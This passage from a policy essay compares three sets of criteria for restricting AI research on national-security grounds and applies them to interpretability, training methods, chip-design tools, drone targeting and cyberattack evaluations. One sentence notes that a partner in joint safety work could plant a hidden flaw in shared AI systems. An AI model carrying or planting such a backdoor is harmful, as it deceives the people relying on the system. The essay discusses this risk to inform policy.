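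Outsiders need this information because the public evidence conflicts. Anthropic's own tests suggested that its Mythos models had started a faster trend in AI progress, but as of August, Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration. Officials who cannot tell which is right may act too late or rush into a crude measure such as a ban on new data centers.

IFP also wants better protection for model weights, action against distillation by foreign rivals and tighter controls on chips. So its case for openness is mainly about improving government decisions, whereas Kantrowitz and the Defense Science Board expected openness to produce better technology. Disclosure meant to inform government also carries different risks from sharing technical work. A company could report what share of its research is now done by AI without explaining how, which would give a Chinese competitor little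 technical help, though a very high figure might encourage that competitor to automate its own research faster.

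## Criteria for deciding which AI research to restrict

The test of relative delay depends on how soon a rival would reach a result on its own, which officials can only guess. Three published sets of criteria break the decision to restrict research into smaller questions. They come from the Corson panel in 1982, JASON's advice to NSF in 2024, and guidelines that two science policy scholars wrote for the Quincy Institute in April 2026.

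### The Corson panel's four conditions

In its report for the National Academies, the panel opposed any restriction on university research, basic or applied, unless the work involved a technology that met all four of these conditions:

- The technology is developing rapidly, and basic science in the field soon leads to applications.
- It has identifiable direct military uses, or it is dual-use and involves techniques of production.
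- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term.
- The United States is the only source of information about it, or the other possible sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

The panel gave two examples of research that should stay open. Work on monoclonal antibodies, proteins used in medicine and laboratory tests, was moving quickly toward use but seemed to offer no significant military advance. Aerodynamic design had obvious military value, but the field was mature and changed too slowly to help the Soviet Union soon. The clearest candidate for restriction was the part of microelectronics where university research could merge into manufacturing. The panel worried about manufacturing because scientific ideas had little practical use without the "recipe" for making a product.

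The conditions do not cover whether a restriction would work, which the panel discussed separately and doubted. It thought that universities could not realistically police seminars and conversations with visitors, and that the most important fact about a technology was probably that it existed, because other governments could start their own programs with confidence once they knew this.

### JASON's advice to NSF

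JASON's *Safeguarding the Research Enterprise* (2024) recommends judging individual projects, because two projects in the same subfield can carry very different risks. A project is "sensitive" if it could feasibly develop into something with a direct and predictable effect on national security. It is "highly sensitive" if reviewers can already show that releasing information about the work would have a significant, direct and predictable effect.

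A sensitive project might need more frequent reports or better cybersecurity, but it would keep the export rules' exclusion for fundamental research. A highly sensitive project might need approval before publication or limits on who can take part, and it would lose the exclusion. The Corson panel proposed contracts for research in its gray area. Research under those contracts could also lose the exclusion, which would make it subject to the export controls the panel wanted to avoid.

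JASON judges how close research is to use by technology readiness levels, a scale from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (a proven system). Uses imagined at levels 1 and 2 often change or fail, and military significance can usually be demonstrated only around levels 5 and 6. For example, research on steering electromagnetic waves through materials raised hopes of invisibility cloaks. Large cloaks proved unworkable, but the research later contributed to antennas for 5G phones. Early secrecy can delay unexpected benefits like this and let bad ideas survive longer.

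Reviewers should also check whether a result would be enough for a military use. A very precise clock may not matter unless it is also small and needs little power. Reviewers should weigh civilian benefits and the American position in the field, since slowing its own researchers is less risky for a country with a clear lead. JASON doubted that controls would stop a determined rival of similar strength.

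### The Quincy Institute's guidelines

*Community Guidelines for Smart Openness in US Research Collaboration* (Wagner and Simon, 2026) sorts whole fields and subfields by the kind of harm that collaboration could cause, its likelihood and its severity. A field is green if all three are low and yellow if at least one is elevated. It is red if two or more are high, or if the consequences would be catastrophic, however unlikely.

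Wagner and Simon would keep green fields open to everyone. Work in yellow fields would be reviewed case by case or, in more sensitive fields, registered and limited to partners from allied countries. Red research would be classified or restricted to Americans. The case for openness is stronger when research is available elsewhere, and Wagner and Simon want the United States to seek out partners in fields where China leads. They rate basic chemistry green partly for that reason.

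One proposal places all AI research in red, the most restricted category, until expert panels can divide the field into narrower areas. Theoretical machine learning and language processing might then move to yellow or green, while autonomous targeting would stay red.

The scheme is still rough, and Wagner and Simon call it a working hypothesis. They compiled the list of fields with help from Anthropic's Claude. It is unclear what a "low" level of a kind of harm means. They rate AI red because two or more of the three factors are "elevated," but under their own rule that makes a field yellow. They also suggest yellow for computer vision in one place and call it high-consequence in another.

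### Why AI is a difficult case

AI methods are unusually general. A cheaper way to train models arguably meets the Corson panel's condition on dual-use production techniques, because a training method is a way of producing a model. It fits JASON's definitions less well, because nobody can predict which of its many uses will matter most.

AI research can also move from paper to product very quickly. A laboratory that already trains large models may be able to try a published method within days. JASON assumed that anyone who copied early research would still have to invest heavily before it became useful, which is true of a new material but may not be true of an AI method.

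Some AI methods take more computing power to test than others. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half of them were developed with less computing power than eight of Nvidia's H100 AI chips provide. Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. Other methods can only be shown to work in large training runs, which fewer organizations can afford and outsiders can more easily detect.

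Companies do much of the most advanced work with their own money, so they never submit the grant proposals that JASON wanted NSF to review. The Corson panel also relied on research contracts. Wagner and Simon's guidelines could in principle cover company research, but they are voluntary.

The condition that the United States be the only source is the hardest to apply. On a literal reading, every new result qualifies, because whoever makes a discovery is its only source until someone else makes it too. A more sensible test is whether anyone else could find the result soon. Few AI methods would pass that test for long, because the best Chinese open model is only about three months behind the best publicly available closed one.

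The panel also had only one enemy in mind, the Soviet Union. In remarks published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, Wallerstein recalled that the panel had foreseen the need for different restrictions once the main threats no longer came from the Soviet bloc, but did no more than note this. Replacing "the Soviet Union" with "China" in the panel's criteria would still leave out criminals and terrorists.

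### The tests applied to five kinds of AI work

None of the three documents covers these exact cases, so the results below are interpretations of their criteria. In the Corson column, China replaces the Soviet Union.

| Research | Corson panel | JASON | Wagner and Simon | Deciding judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (how a model arrives at its answers) | Open, as it gives no near-term military advantage | Usually not sensitive | Red for now, perhaps yellow or green later | Whether it also makes models much more capable |
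| An efficient training method | Open if China could soon find it | Probably sensitive at most | Red for now, perhaps yellow or green later | How soon China would find it |
| Chip-design software | Restriction possible for advanced tools | Sensitive, or highly sensitive if nearly ready for use | Red for the most advanced chips, yellow for general circuit design | Whether China has an equivalent |
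| Target recognition for drones | Restriction possible, unless China can already do it | Highly sensitive if nearly ready for use | Red | What it adds to China's abilities |
| Measurements of a model's ability to attack computers | Scores open, working attacks possibly restricted | Scores usually not sensitive, working attacks highly sensitive | Yellow if defensive, red if offensive | How much detail the results contain |

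The tests give the most similar results for working cyberattacks and for targeting systems that are nearly ready for use. They differ most on the training method. The Corson conditions would probably leave it unrestricted because Chinese laboratories could find a similar method, whereas Wagner and Simon's provisional rating would restrict it until experts decided otherwise.

Safety research can also make models more useful, so even interpretability is not an easy case for openness. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of training models on people's ratings of their answers, which improves both safety and performance. The paper also warns that joint work could expose secrets or let a partner plant a hidden flaw in shared systems. It lists methods of verifying AI agreements among the most suitable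 subjects for cooperation between rivals. Interpretability may likewise reduce dangers that both countries face. JASON's reviewers could count that as a benefit, but the Corson conditions do not include it.

A restriction on chip-design software is more likely to work. Scher names three main suppliers (Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA) and notes that designers also need technical files specific to the factory that will make the chip. A government can regulate a few suppliers much more easily than thousands of researchers. But a published algorithm for arranging circuits is harder to control than a finished commercial program.

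The drone case shows a weakness in the Corson conditions. Read literally, they would leave even a targeting system unrestricted if China could build one as good. But the panel also wanted to keep secret any information about weapons that would help an enemy develop countermeasures. An enemy who knew which images confused the system could use them to hide its vehicles, however good its own drones were. A general method for recognizing objects is different, because driverless cars need it too.

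For research that measures AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks, the best approach is probably to publish the results but restrict the attack code. Hospitals and banks can use published scores to judge how urgently they need better defenses, whereas criminals could use working attack code. *Sovereign by necessity?*, a 2026 paper on export controls, points out that allied defenders also need the capabilities that justify restrictions. Broad rules can hurt those defenders. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement among dozens of countries, added intrusion software to its list of controlled items. Critics objected that this hindered routine work such as sharing information about security flaws across borders, according to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026).

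### Fields, partners or projects

Lists of fields are easy for researchers to check but hard for officials to write well. The Corson panel called for drastic cuts to the Pentagon's roughly 700-page list of critical technologies. In 2006 Congress's audit office found the same list largely out of date, according to Wagner and Simon. JASON noted that applicants could describe some projects as either robotics or AI under the Energy Department's list, and that only one of those descriptions would bring extra controls.

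Lists of restricted partners avoid arguments over what counts as AI, but they also restrict harmless work. Canada reduces this problem by combining a list of partners with a list of sensitive research areas. Neither kind of list helps with a result that would be dangerous no matter who had it, because deciding whether to restrict it requires judging the result itself.

### Stage of development

Restricting research only when it is close to use leaves early work, in which most ideas fail, unrestricted. Technology readiness levels suit drone targeting and chip-design tools, which go through prototypes and field tests, but they suit training methods less well because these may have no separate prototype stage.

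For training methods, a successful large-scale test would be a better dividing line. Nobody knows whether a method matters until it passes such a test, and by then the result is more valuable and only a few organizations are likely to have it. But most of those organizations are companies that already keep such results secret, so a government rule would add little unless it also improved their security.

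### Review before funding or before publication

JASON wanted NSF to identify sensitive projects before sending them to outside reviewers. Applicants who thought their work might be sensitive would state its intended use, its readiness level at the start and end of the project, and any security implications beyond those of published work. NSF staff would make their own assessment whatever the applicant said. Early review lets researchers decline the conditions before starting work, and it prevents doctoral students from learning in their final year that they cannot publish their theses.

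It cannot catch unexpected results, though. While testing new models, Anthropic and OpenAI found the cryptographic weaknesses they are now withholding. Review before publication would catch such results, but by then colleagues and visitors may already know them. AI researchers also often post papers online before a journal or conference accepts them. The Corson panel's 60-day review would use up most of a three-month lead, and a competitor might publish first.

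*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) reports that the major AI conferences do not systematically assess dual-use risks. It proposes that authors list foreseeable military uses when they submit a paper, which might make some of them reconsider. It also suggests attaching conditions on use to published research, but a foreign army would have little reason to obey them.

A further option is to let approved people use sensitive research without giving them a copy. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests providing access through monitored cloud services that check identities and record each use. This could work for a model or an attack tool, but it would do little to protect a training method, which one researcher can simply explain to another.

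### Expiry dates

According to the Corson panel, many technology company leaders wanted the government to lift controls promptly once a technology was no longer state of the art or the United States no longer had a monopoly on it. None of the three sets of criteria includes an automatic end date. Wagner and Simon propose reviewing their categories yearly, which is slow for AI.

A restriction on a training method could lapse after six months unless officials showed that rivals still lacked the method. A fixed date would suit a security flaw less well, because the danger lasts until most users have replaced the vulnerable system. Officials can also renew restrictions out of habit, much as they left many invention secrecy orders in place for decades, so someone outside the agency that imposed a restriction should check the reasons for extending it.

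### The burden of proof

In doubtful cases, the result depends on who bears the burden of proof. Under the Corson conditions, research stays open unless officials can show that all four apply. Wagner and Simon's provisional rating reverses this for AI by keeping the whole field red until experts find parts of it safe. The European formula "as open as possible and as closed as necessary" does not specify who must show that closure is necessary. Biggs (2026), in *Moving Past a Binary Framework*, argues that this common framing has unintended consequences.

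Requiring researchers to prove that publication is safe makes sense for the few results that would give a stranger a ready means of causing serious harm, such as working attacks on widely used software. Nobody can take back a published method, as Judge Warren reasoned about the hydrogen bomb article. But if officials applied this rule to every AI paper with a conceivable military use, they would close most of the field. For other research, including most training methods, those who want a restriction should have to justify it.

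Officials will sometimes get these judgments wrong, so outsiders need a way to check them. *Sovereign by necessity?* calls on governments to publish their criteria and process. The Corson panel wanted the government to keep a regular count of the restrictions it placed on research through contracts. Such a count could omit sensitive details and still show which fields the restrictions affected and how long they lasted.
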